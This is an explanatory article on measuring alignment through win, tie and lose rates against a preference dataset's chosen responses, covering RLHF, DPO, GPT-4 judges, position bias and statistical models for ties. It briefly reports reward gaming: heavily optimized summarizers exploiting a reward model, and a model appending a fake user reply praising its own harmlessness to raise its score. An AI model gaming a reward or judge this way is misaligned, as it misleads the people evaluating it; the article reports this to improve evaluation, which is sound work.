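# Win, tie and lose rates as a measure of alignment: comparing a model's answers with the chosen responses of a preference dataset

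## What does it mean for a model to beat the chosen response?

In research on aligning language models, which means training them to behave as people want, a win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to an opponent's response to the same prompt. The judge may be a person or another language model, very often OpenAI's GPT-4. In one common form of the test, the opponent is the chosen response already in the preference dataset, which a human rater picked as the better one. A model beats the chosen response when the judge prefers the model's answer.

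### Preference datasets

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the one that a rater preferred. For example, an entry might have the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and the responses "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a firm one" and "It depends on the egg." If the rater picks the first, it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected response. The rater has to pick one even if both are bad, so the label only shows that the chosen response was preferred to the rejected one.

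Much of the early work used two datasets. One is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers, most from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, typed messages to a chatbot and saw two replies at each turn. Both replies were written by language models, mainly ones with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For the helpful part, workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the chosen response there is the one they did not pick. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, mistakenly call the HH responses human-written.

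Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. They dropped every pair for which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so HH contains no ties, although comparing a model's answers with its responses may produce many. They let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When Anthropic researchers later labelled about 320 of the pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A chosen response is also not necessarily good. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read some 4,200 chosen conversations from the harmless part and found 43.7% of them harmful.

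The other dataset consists of summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", and researchers had already gathered about three million such posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) filtered these to 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then had contractors label nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries. By their count, fewer than half of those pairs include the poster's summary, and the rest compare one model's summary with another's.

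The standard comparison on TL;DR is with the summary that the poster wrote, whether or not any rater ever preferred it to another, whereas on HH it is with the chosen response. "Reference response" is the general term for the fixed text that a model's answer is compared with.

Labels on real pairs can be close calls. Stiennon and colleagues print one deliberately hard case, a post by someone dreading the search for a wedding dress without a mother to help. One summary covered both of the poster's worries, the dresses and the bridal party, but got the worry about dresses slightly wrong. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

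### Preference training

Preference training begins with a starting model, which has usually learned the task already by imitating good examples of it. In the older recipe, developers next fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score *r*. They adjust this network until its scores reproduce the raters' labels, on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

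P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model keeps the output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, substitutes for *r* the quantity

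β × log(probability of the response under the trained model ÷ its probability under the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty against drift. Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones directly.

With either method, good results on the training data do not show whether the model now writes better. A network can rank the dataset's pairs correctly while the model trained on them produces sentences unlike any that a rater has seen. Stiennon and colleagues found this problem when they optimized a series of models increasingly hard against an early reward model and asked labellers to compare the output with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The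 reward score alone could not have revealed this, so people had to read the new text. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's companion article to the study, includes one such summary, of a post by a 28-year-old wondering whether to take up gymnastics, which begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

Researchers can avoid the problem on tasks where they know the true score. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and defined "positive" as whatever a particular classifier rated positive, so the classifier could grade the results. No equivalent scoring function exists for a good summary or a helpful reply, so the researchers used win rates for those tasks.

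### Wins, ties and losses

To measure a win rate, researchers have the model respond to prompts held back from training, then show a judge each response beside the chosen response to the same prompt. Suppose the judge prefers the model's response on five of ten prompts, prefers the chosen response on three and cannot choose between them on two. The win rate is 50%, the tie rate 20% and the lose rate 30%.

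The win rate alone would mislead here, because a model with 50% wins and 30% losses is ahead of its opponent, while one with 50% wins and 50% losses is even with it. Leaving the ties out of the first model's ten verdicts would raise its win rate to 62.5% (five out of eight), so a reader has to know how the researchers counted ties. The rates also don't measure margins, since a narrow preference and an overwhelming one each count as one win.

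Yuan and colleagues published an early comparison that counted wins, ties and losses. They trained a model on HH with their own ranking method, and human raters compared its responses with the dataset's chosen responses on 100 pairs. The model won 59, tied 30 and lost 11.

### The summarization studies of 2019 and 2020

The practice goes back to work on summarization at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model on human choices among summaries and found that labellers preferred its output even to the human-written reference summaries. This result was doubtful, since the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers may have treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, and they did not prefer the model's summaries to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. When choosing among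 four TL;DR summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among themselves and 25% by chance. Ziegler and colleagues warned that testing a model on the same pool of people who trained it was "perilous", because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how those people judge.

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, first tried to fix the labelling. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. New labellers completed a paid training set, and on some items they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers did not keep labellers who were too slow or disagreed too often. In the main task, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. They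 then rated on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could track agreement. The researchers held office hours and discussed disagreements by video call.

Agreement was well above the 2019 level, although the two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the later study mostly used pairs and the earlier one used sets of four. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). Both figures exclude comparisons on which someone was indifferent and come from pairs written by a single small model. On the comparisons behind the study's main win rates, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with other labellers equally often. A trained labeller could therefore stand in for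 a researcher about as well as another researcher could. Two careful people still gave opposite verdicts on roughly one pair in four, so a single verdict is weak evidence, and the measure is therefore a rate over many comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they trained the labellers to share those judgments. The win rate therefore measures how often a model's summary beat the poster's by the researchers' standard, which may differ from that of Reddit's readers.

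By that standard, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of its comparisons with the posters' reference summaries. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate those summaries, won 43%. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on human feedback won about 70%.

Length accounts for some of that. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models' summaries had grown toward the 48-token limit. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to their human comparisons. It predicted which summary a labeller would prefer from which models (or people) had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, which corresponds to equal lengths, lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's expected win rate from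 about 70% to about 65%. At that model size, length explained about a third of the gap between human-feedback training and imitation. The model still had an advantage after this adjustment, but over summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, and OpenAI cautioned that these were not of the highest possible quality.

### What the win rate replaced

Before these studies, researchers mostly graded generated text by its overlap with a reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written one. BLEU is a similar measure for translations. Both take little compute and give the same score every time, and several groups had even used them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

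An overlap score treats the reference as the right answer, so a copy of it gets the highest possible score, and a summary that improves on it by using different words loses points. This does little damage while models write worse than the reference, but once they write better, the score stops tracking quality. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they compared pairs of summaries. For pairs from their imitation-trained models, labellers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the human-feedback model, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. On TL;DR, the human-feedback models even scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the imitation-trained models, although labellers preferred the human-feedback models. When the team selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by reward model.

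With a win rate, a model can get credit for surpassing the reference instead of only for matching it. But someone has to judge every pair, which in 2020 took contractors and months of supervision. Three years later, Rafailov and colleagues kept the design but used GPT-4 as the judge. It compared their models' output with the posters' summaries on TL;DR and with the chosen responses on HH. On TL;DR, DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%. DPO's figure matches the 61% from 2020, but it came from a different judge, which worked from a written prompt instead of the training that labellers received.

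## How is the comparison carried out, step by step?

Rafailov and colleagues describe their test in enough detail for it to serve as a worked example. Each step, from picking the prompts to counting the verdicts, requires a choice, and some choices can change the result by more than the four percentage points that separate DPO from PPO on TL;DR.

### Choosing the prompts

Researchers draw the prompts from the test split, a part of the dataset kept separate from the training data, because a model can do well on prompts it was trained on by repeating parts of the chosen responses it saw. Rafailov and colleagues did this for both TL;DR and HH. On HH they also kept only the conversations with one message from a person and one reply.

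Other HH conversations run for several turns, and the judge needs the earlier turns to compare the replies. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a person wants whiter clothes, learns that vinegar can bleach them, and then says they are thinking of using Clorox as well. The model replied that Clorox would work too, while the dataset's response was that Clorox is more toxic and harmful than vinegar. A judge who saw only the last message might prefer the model's reply and miss the risk that the person would mix the two products, which releases chlorine gas.

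In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) had a very small language model label most of the preference data. They trained larger models on those labels, giving more weight to the ones the small model was more confident about. They also selected HH examples differently, dropping those of more than 512 tokens and testing on a mix of the helpful and harmless parts. Both papers report win rates on "HH", but for different sets of conversations.

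New prompts can change a win rate a lot. Rafailov and colleagues had the models they trained on Reddit posts summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. They changed the judge prompt only by replacing "forum post" with "news article". At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of the comparisons with the articles' reference summaries and PPO won 26%, compared with 61% and 57% on Reddit. The reference summaries changed along with the prompts, so the drop may come from better reference summaries, worse model output, or both. DPO's lead over PPO also grew, from 4 points to 10.

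### Generating the answers

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. The temperature, *T*, controls how it picks. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Between 0 and 1, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one before drawing. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%. A higher temperature therefore gives more varied text with more mistakes.

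Rafailov and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on TL;DR. DPO's win rate was 61% at temperature 0, and PPO's best was 57%, also at temperature 0. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, the 6-billion-parameter model from which both methods' models were built. DPO's rate fell much less. Testing only at temperature 1 would therefore have shown a much larger gap between the two methods.

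When researchers use the test prompts to find each method's best temperature, the win rates they report tend to be too high, because each measured rate is partly luck and they are reporting the highest of several. They can avoid this by choosing the temperature on one set of prompts and reporting the win rate on another.

On HH, where the opponent was the chosen response, Rafailov and colleagues started from Pythia-2.8B, a general language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. The resulting model beat the chosen responses more often than not, though the paper shows win rates only as curves, without percentages. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to do this. Drawing 128 answers to each prompt from the imitation-trained model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest worked about as well, but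 took much more computation. They had no good PPO result for comparison. They tried a publicly available PPO model trained on HH, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than plain Pythia-2.8B. The HH result is therefore weaker evidence that DPO is better than PPO than the TL;DR result is.

Researchers also limit the length of the answers, and a low limit can cut an answer off. In one of the DPO paper's examples, a person asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO model wrote a long paragraph, falsely stating that African Americans were then the country's dominant ethnic group. It then offered to write the essay, asked what kind the person wanted, and reached the limit while repeating the offer. The chosen response was short and asked what the essay was about. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answer because it had more detail.

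A high token limit can instead leave the judge comparing very different kinds of text. Afzali and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens, even for summaries of Reddit posts. One summary they print is about 100 words long, while the posters' own summaries in the filtered TL;DR data have at most 48 tokens.

### Trimming and pairing

Models trained on conversations often continue past the end of their own reply, writing the person's next message and then another reply. Yuan and colleagues cut each output at the first "Human:" or "Assistant:", the labels that mark a new speaker in HH. They did this mainly because the extra text could raise the score from their reward model. Without the cut, their model could ask whether its response had been harmless and helpful, then write the person's answer that it very much was. Such text might also influence a judge that is a language model.

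Stray text can also make an opponent too easy to beat. Afzali and colleagues print several summaries by their starting model, which was trained only to imitate chosen responses. One reads, in full, "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content." In another, the model repeats that instruction, copies the post and then writes that it will summarize it. Almost any summary would beat these, so such wins are weak evidence of what preference training achieved. Researchers need to apply the same trimming rule to both responses.

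They then pair each answer with the reference response to the same prompt and replace the names of the sources with neutral labels such as A and B. A human rater who knew which response came from the new model might favour it, especially if the rater had helped build the model. The labels don't hide everything, because an answer that breaks off mid-sentence almost certainly came from a model with a length limit.

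### Asking the judge

Rafailov and colleagues wrote two prompts for judging summaries. In the simple one, they asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the post's most important points. In the concise one, they added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and a reminder that a good summary is precise and concise. They wrote the second prompt because GPT-4, given the first, chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to those of human raters.

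| Judge and task | Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on summaries, simple (Rafailov and colleagues) | Which summary better covers the most important points? | A or B |
| GPT-4 on summaries, concise (Rafailov and colleagues) | The same, without irrelevant details | A or B |
| GPT-4 on dialogue (Rafailov and colleagues) | Which response is more helpful? | A or B |
| Volunteers on summaries (Rafailov and colleagues) | The same as in the simple prompt | A, B or "I can't tell" |
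| GPT-4 on dialogue (Afzali and colleagues) | Which response is better in helpfulness and harmlessness? | A or B |
| GPT-4 on summaries (Afzali and colleagues) | Which summary is more accurate, concise, faithful and helpful overall? | A or B |

The added words changed which model won in a side test where Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with PPO's instead of the posters'. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary 47% of the time with the simple prompt, which puts PPO ahead, and 54% of the time with the concise prompt. The test used only 150 pairs, so the change comes to about ten verdicts. The effect also varied by model. With the concise prompt, the starting model's win rate against PPO rose from 27% to 32%, while the win rate of PPO at temperature 1 against PPO at temperature 0 fell from 13% to 12%.

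In all three of their prompts, GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison first and then give only the letter A or B on a new line. The order matters because a language model produces each token on the basis of the text before it, so a verdict that comes after the comparison can draw on it. The sentence also lets readers check individual verdicts, and some of the published ones are poor. To the question "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The chosen response was "11". GPT-4 picked the chosen response and called it direct and accurate. (The paper prints exactly the same explanation under a question about the Second World War, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

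A judge may also use criteria that are not in its prompt. In one HH example, a person asked for the home address of an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune. The DPO model refused, while the chosen response gave some background on the family and mentioned its ranch in Colorado. Although the judging prompt was only about helpfulness, GPT-4 chose the refusal, citing privacy and the law. Afzali and colleagues named harmlessness in their judging prompt, so readers at least know that it was supposed to count.

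None of the GPT-4 prompts in the table allows a tie. Other researchers let the judge declare a tie when two responses are equally good, and this can change the win rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 are clearly better than the reference response, 25 are clearly worse and 35 are about equal to it. A judge that can declare ties can report 40 wins, 35 ties and 25 losses. A judge that can't has to pick a winner in the 35 equal pairs. If it splits them evenly, the win rate is 57.5%. If it always picks the longer answer in those pairs and the model's answers are longer, the win rate is 75%. In the extreme case, the two responses are identical. Afzali and colleagues print a pair from HH in which both are "You're welcome."

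### Instructions for human raters

The two early studies instructed their human raters differently. Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, and gave each of them 25 pairs of summaries to compare in an online survey. The volunteers answered the question from the simple prompt, which doesn't mention conciseness, while the GPT-4 judge behind the main results was given different wording. They could choose "I can't tell", but were told to do so "rarely, if at all", and only when the summaries were nearly identical. They chose it for about 1% of their judgments.

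Yuan and colleagues hired two labellers, described only as educated, to mark each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie. They published no further instructions. The labellers marked 30% of the comparisons with the chosen responses as ties. The task and the opponent differed from those in the DPO study, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference between 1% and 30%, but raters told to avoid ties will surely report fewer of them.

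Their two labellers also seem to have disagreed about what counted as a tie. Of the 19 pairs that both judged, they gave the same label to 12 and opposite verdicts on one. On the other six, one labeller called a tie and the other picked a winner. Clearer instructions about when to call a tie might have prevented most of these six disagreements.

### Order effects

A judge, whether a language model or a tired person, may favour whichever response comes first or whichever comes second. To measure this position bias, researchers use an order swap, in which the judge compares each pair twice with the responses in opposite positions. If position has no effect, the judge will pick the first response in half of its verdicts.

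Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. The model's answer wins both times on 50 pairs and loses both times on 30. On the remaining 20, the verdict changes with the order. In 16 of these the judge picks whichever response comes first, and in 4 it picks whichever comes second. If the model's answer always came first, its win rate would be 66% (50 plus 16), and if it always came second, 54% (50 plus 4). Over the 200 verdicts, the judge picks the first response 112 times, or 56%.

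Some flips are not due to position, because a judge run at a temperature above 0 can give different verdicts on the same text. Chance alone would split the 20 flips about evenly between the two directions, so a split of 16 to 4 suggests a real bias toward the first position. Researchers can also repeat some comparisons without swapping the order to see how often the verdict changes.

Judging each pair once, in random order, takes fewer judgments, and Rafailov and colleagues did this. Neither side then has an advantage on average, and the win rate in the example is about 60%, halfway between 66% and 54%. But position still decides the verdict on some pairs, which adds roughly equal numbers of wins and losses and pulls the win rate towards 50%. A judge that always picked the first response would give every model about 50%. In the example, the model wins 62.5% of the 80 pairs with a stable verdict.

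Swapping requires twice as many verdicts, but each response appears in each position exactly once per pair, so the balance doesn't depend on chance. Researchers can also see which verdicts depend on the order, and must then decide how to count them. Some treat them as ties.

### Reading the verdicts and computing the rate

When the judge is a language model, a short program usually reads the verdict from its output. Rafailov and colleagues made this easy by specifying the format of the last line, "Preferred:" or "More helpful:" followed by a letter. The judge may still give no letter or both letters, or refuse to compare the responses. Afzali and colleagues required an "exact format" in which the key word is misspelled as "Prefered". If GPT-4 corrected the spelling, a program that looked for the misspelled word would miss the verdict.

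Researchers can drop unreadable verdicts, ask the judge again, or count them as something other than a win. With 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 unreadable verdicts, the win rate is 61% if they drop the unreadable ones and 55% if they keep them in the total. This six-point difference is larger than the difference between the win rates of DPO and PPO on TL;DR.

When the judge can only answer A or B, every comparison is a win or a loss, so DPO's win rate of 61% on TL;DR means it lost about 39% of comparisons. If ties were allowed, a model with the same win rate could have fewer losses.

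The number of comparisons is not always clear. Yuan and colleagues report 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses, which add up to 100, but their appendix describes a sample of 25 pairs for each comparison. Even if both labellers judged all 25 pairs, there would be only 50 verdicts, and 59% of 50 is not a whole number.

### The protocol in 2026

Afzali and colleagues still used much of this procedure three years after the DPO paper. They trained on HH, TL;DR and a newer dataset. GPT-4 was still the judge, and it wrote a one-sentence comparison followed by A or B on a new line. Their questions were broader than the DPO paper's, as the table above shows, and they generated answers at a temperature of 0.95 instead of 0.

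The GPT-4 win rate had become a secondary measure, though, and appears in an appendix. For their main results they also used a win rate, but with a reward model as the judge. They scored the trained model's and the starting model's answers and counted how often the trained model's answer scored higher. The reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the two cannot affect the scores.

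Afzali and colleagues leave out some details that Rafailov and colleagues gave. They identify their judge only as "GPT-4", whereas Rafailov and colleagues named the exact version, gpt-4-0314. Afzali and colleagues also do not mention randomizing or swapping the order of the answers, and in their printed template the model's answer is always A. If they ran the template as printed, any position bias would raise or lower all of their win rates. It would distort the comparison between training methods less, since every method's answers would have been in the same position.

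It is also unclear what the model's answers were compared with. The caption to their results says the starting model, but in the template, response B is the chosen response. On TL;DR, their largest model trained with their version of DPO won 66.0% of comparisons according to the reward model and 86.5% according to GPT-4. If the opponent was the starting model both times, the two judges' win rates differ by about 20 points on the same comparison. If GPT-4 compared the answers with the chosen responses, the two figures come from different comparisons and the judges may not disagree.

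### What a report must state

To repeat a comparison and get about the same win rate, other researchers need to know:

- the dataset and its version, the split, any filters, and the number of prompts
- the opponent: the chosen response, a summary by the original poster, or another model's answer
- the temperature and length limit for the answers, and how the researchers chose the temperature
- the rule for trimming stray text, and whether it applied to both responses
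- the exact version of the judge model and its own temperature, or the number of human raters, who they were and how many of them judged each pair
- the full text of the judge prompt or the raters' instructions, including whether a tie was allowed
- whether the order was fixed, random or swapped, and, if swapped, how many verdicts flipped
- what happened to ties and unreadable verdicts
- the numbers of wins, ties and losses, as well as the percentage

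It also helps to publish the responses and verdicts. When a company withdraws the model used as the judge, nobody can rerun the original comparison, but anyone who has the responses can still have a new model judge them.

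## What is a tie, and how should it be counted?

A tie can arise in three ways. The judge may declare a tie, the two responses may receive equal scores, or the judge may change its verdict when the order of the responses is reversed. A results table can combine all three in one column, although they mean different things.

### Where ties come from

A declared tie can mean that both responses are good, that both are bad, or that the judge could not decide. People tend to declare ties more often than GPT-4 does.

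Two responses can get equal scores when a judge rates each one separately. A reward model's scores have many decimals, so they are rarely identical, but coarser scales easily produce ties. In a side experiment, Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate responses from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and added the four ratings. Only 17 totals are possible, so an accurate but clumsy response can get the same total as a fluent one that contains a mistake.

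Rounding also creates ties, sometimes on purpose. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems for scientific research by their scores on machine learning tasks. Some of the scores came from other researchers, who had published them to three decimals, so Yu and colleagues rounded their own to three to keep extra digits from breaking a tie. On one biomedical task, five of the seven entries scored a perfect 1.000 because the answers had leaked into the data. Those ties came from a faulty test and did not measure the systems' performance, and the researchers left the task out of their win rates.

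The third source of ties is swapping the order in which the judge sees the two answers. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare sets of hypotheses that other models had proposed from incomplete evidence. The judge chose among five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", which gave A 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points. Each pair was judged in both orders and the points were averaged. If the judge slightly prefers whichever set comes first, A gets 0.75 in one order and 0.25 in the other. The average is 0.5, the same as if the judge had declared a tie both times. The paper therefore also marks the pairs on which both orders favour the same side, so readers can see whether the judge was indifferent or inconsistent.

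### Six ways to report the result

Let *W*, *T* and *L* be the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and *n* their sum.

The raw win rate, *W*/*n*, is the share of comparisons that the model won outright. Yu and colleagues use it, counting a tie as "a win for neither". On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by win rate, "raw" instead means that the rate is not adjusted for response length. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the word in that sense in *SP2DPO*.

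The half-tie score, (*W* + *T*/2)/*n*, is the expected win rate if a fair coin settled every tie. The net win rate, (*W* − *L*)/*n*, is the win rate minus the lose rate. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the half-tie score to rank four versions of a question-answering system and the net win rate to measure a judge's bias.

The decisive win rate, *W*/(*W* + *L*), is the share of non-tied comparisons in which the judge picked the model. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a version of this rule by ignoring draws when they update chatbot ratings.

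The win-or-tie rate, (*W* + *T*)/*n*, is the share of comparisons in which the model did at least as well as its opponent. OpenAI uses it for GDPval, a test of AI on professional work. Researchers can also publish all three shares, as Yuan and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

Yuan and colleagues ran human comparisons of a model they had trained on HH against three alternatives: the chosen responses, a PPO model built from the same starting model, and a version of their own model trained for another round on responses the model had written. The table shows the wins, ties and losses from each comparison and the result of each formula.

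| Measure | Formula | Chosen responses (59/30/11) | PPO model (27/48/25) | Further-trained version (0/90/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | *W*/*n* | 59% | 27% | 0% |
| Half-tie score | (*W* + *T*/2)/*n* | 74% | 51% | 45% |
| Decisive win rate | *W*/(*W* + *L*) | 84% | 52% | 0% |
| Win-or-tie rate | (*W* + *T*)/*n* | 89% | 75% | 90% |
| Net win rate | (*W* − *L*)/*n* | +48 points | +2 points | −10 points |

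Against the further-trained version, the model scores 0%, 45% or 90%, depending on how ties are counted, and all three figures are correct. A reader who saw only the 0% would think the model had lost badly, although the raters saw no difference on nine pairs out of ten. The 90% is just as misleading, because it makes the model's result against the further-trained version, which it never beat, look slightly better than its result against the chosen responses, which it beat 59 times.

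The comparison with PPO is nearly even, but a reader who assumes that 50% means equality would mistake its raw win rate of 27% for a large loss. The half-tie score and the decisive win rate can be read that way, because they are above 50% exactly when wins outnumber losses. When there are ties, 50% does not mean equality for the raw win rate or the win-or-tie rate.

Some of the measures carry the same information. The half-tie score is always 50% plus half the net win rate, so the two rank models identically. The decisive win rate is further from 50% than the half-tie score, and the gap grows with the tie rate:

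half-tie score − 50% = (decisive win rate − 50%) × (1 − tie rate)

Against the chosen responses, the decisive win rate is about 34 points above 50%. Because 30% of comparisons are ties, the half-tie score is only 70% as far above 50%, or about 24 points.

Yuan and colleagues' raters often disagreed about what counted as a tie. Another version of the paper, with 100 scored pairs for each comparison, reports that two raters agreed on 57.7% of the pairs they shared and picked opposite winners on 15.6%. On the remaining 26.7%, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner.

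When there is room for only one number, one reason to prefer the half-tie score is that it depends less on how readily the rater calls ties. Suppose the rater had called no ties when comparing the model's answers with the chosen responses, and had split the 30 tied pairs evenly. The raw win rate would have risen from 59% to 74% with no change in the responses, while the half-tie score would have stayed at 74%. The half-tie score can therefore also be roughly compared with results from studies in which the judge had to answer A or B, although a forced judge may not split close pairs evenly.

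A single number can't replace the separate counts of wins, ties and losses. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that skipping training examples on which the reward model seemed unreliable raised a model's win rate against its starting model from 57.3% to 62.5%. If ties were counted as half a win, the whole gain of 5.2 points could come from losses that became ties on 10.4% of the prompts, with no additional wins. If only wins were counted, there must have been additional wins, but all of them could have been ties before.

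### Wins or ties against human professionals

GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from the same fields compare an AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and grade it as better, as good or worse. Gizmodo reported that in the first results, on 220 of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest combined win and tie rate, at 47.6%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the same 47.6% as how often the AI did better than an expert, which counts every tie as a win.

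By December 2025 the figure had risen to 70.9%, which *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) called a "win rate against industry professionals", though it includes ties as well as wins. In updated results, the top model's combined rate of wins and ties is roughly 74%.

Subtracting the win-or-tie rate from 100% gives the lose rate. A win-or-tie rate of 47.6% means the graders preferred the expert's work in 52.4% of comparisons, and a rate of 70.9% means they preferred it in 29.1%. The share in which the AI did better can't be calculated without the tie rate. An AI can also have a win-or-tie rate above 50% and still lose more often than it wins. For example, 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses give a win-or-tie rate of 55%.

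Counting ties in this way makes sense for someone deciding whether AI could do a task in place of a person, since equally good work would be enough. The resulting score is less useful as evidence that AI surpasses people, because a system that handed in an exact copy of the expert's work would be expected to score 100%.

### Models with a parameter for ties

When many models play one another, researchers usually want a single strength for each. The Bradley–Terry model, on which the reward-model formula for preference training also rests, gives every competitor a positive strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). This leaves no probability for a tie. A common workaround is to enter each tie as half a win and half a loss. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, consider it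 more natural to use a model that includes ties, and describe one that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970:

P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*))

P(B wins) = *b* / (*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*))

P(tie) = ν√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*))

The parameter ν (nu) controls how common ties are. At ν = 0 there are none, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967. In their model, the judge perceives the difference between two competitors with some random error and declares a tie if it seems smaller than a threshold. A parameter κ (kappa), which is at least 1, sets the threshold:

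P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + κ*b*)

P(B wins) = *b* / (*b* + κ*a*)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1)*ab* / ((*a* + κ*b*)(*b* + κ*a*))

With ν = 1 in Davidson's model or κ = 2 in Rao and Kupper's, two equally strong competitors each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A is twice as strong as B, Davidson's model gives A 45% wins, 32% ties and 23% losses, and Rao and Kupper's gives 50%, 30% and 20%.

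In Davidson's model, A's wins outnumber its losses by two to one, the same as the ratio of their strengths, for any value of ν. In Rao and Kupper's model, the ratio is 2.5 to one, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker competitor's wins into ties. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live, also uses a threshold but assumes a bell-shaped error.

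In Davidson's model, the ratio of strengths for a single pair of competitors is *W*/*L*, and ν is *T*/√(*WL*). The 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses against PPO give a ratio of 1.08 and a ν of 1.85. The 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses against the chosen responses give a ratio of 5.4 and a ν of 1.18. If ν had been 1.85 against the chosen responses too, the model would have tied with them about 40% of the time instead of 30%.

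The gap may be partly chance, but similarity between the two trained models is also a plausible reason. They began as the same model and learned from the same reward model, so they probably write more like each other than like the dataset. Similarity would also help explain the 90 ties with the further-trained version. That comparison has no wins, so the formula for ν divides by zero and the comparison has no finite solution on its own. Researchers would have to fit it together with other comparisons that share the same ν.

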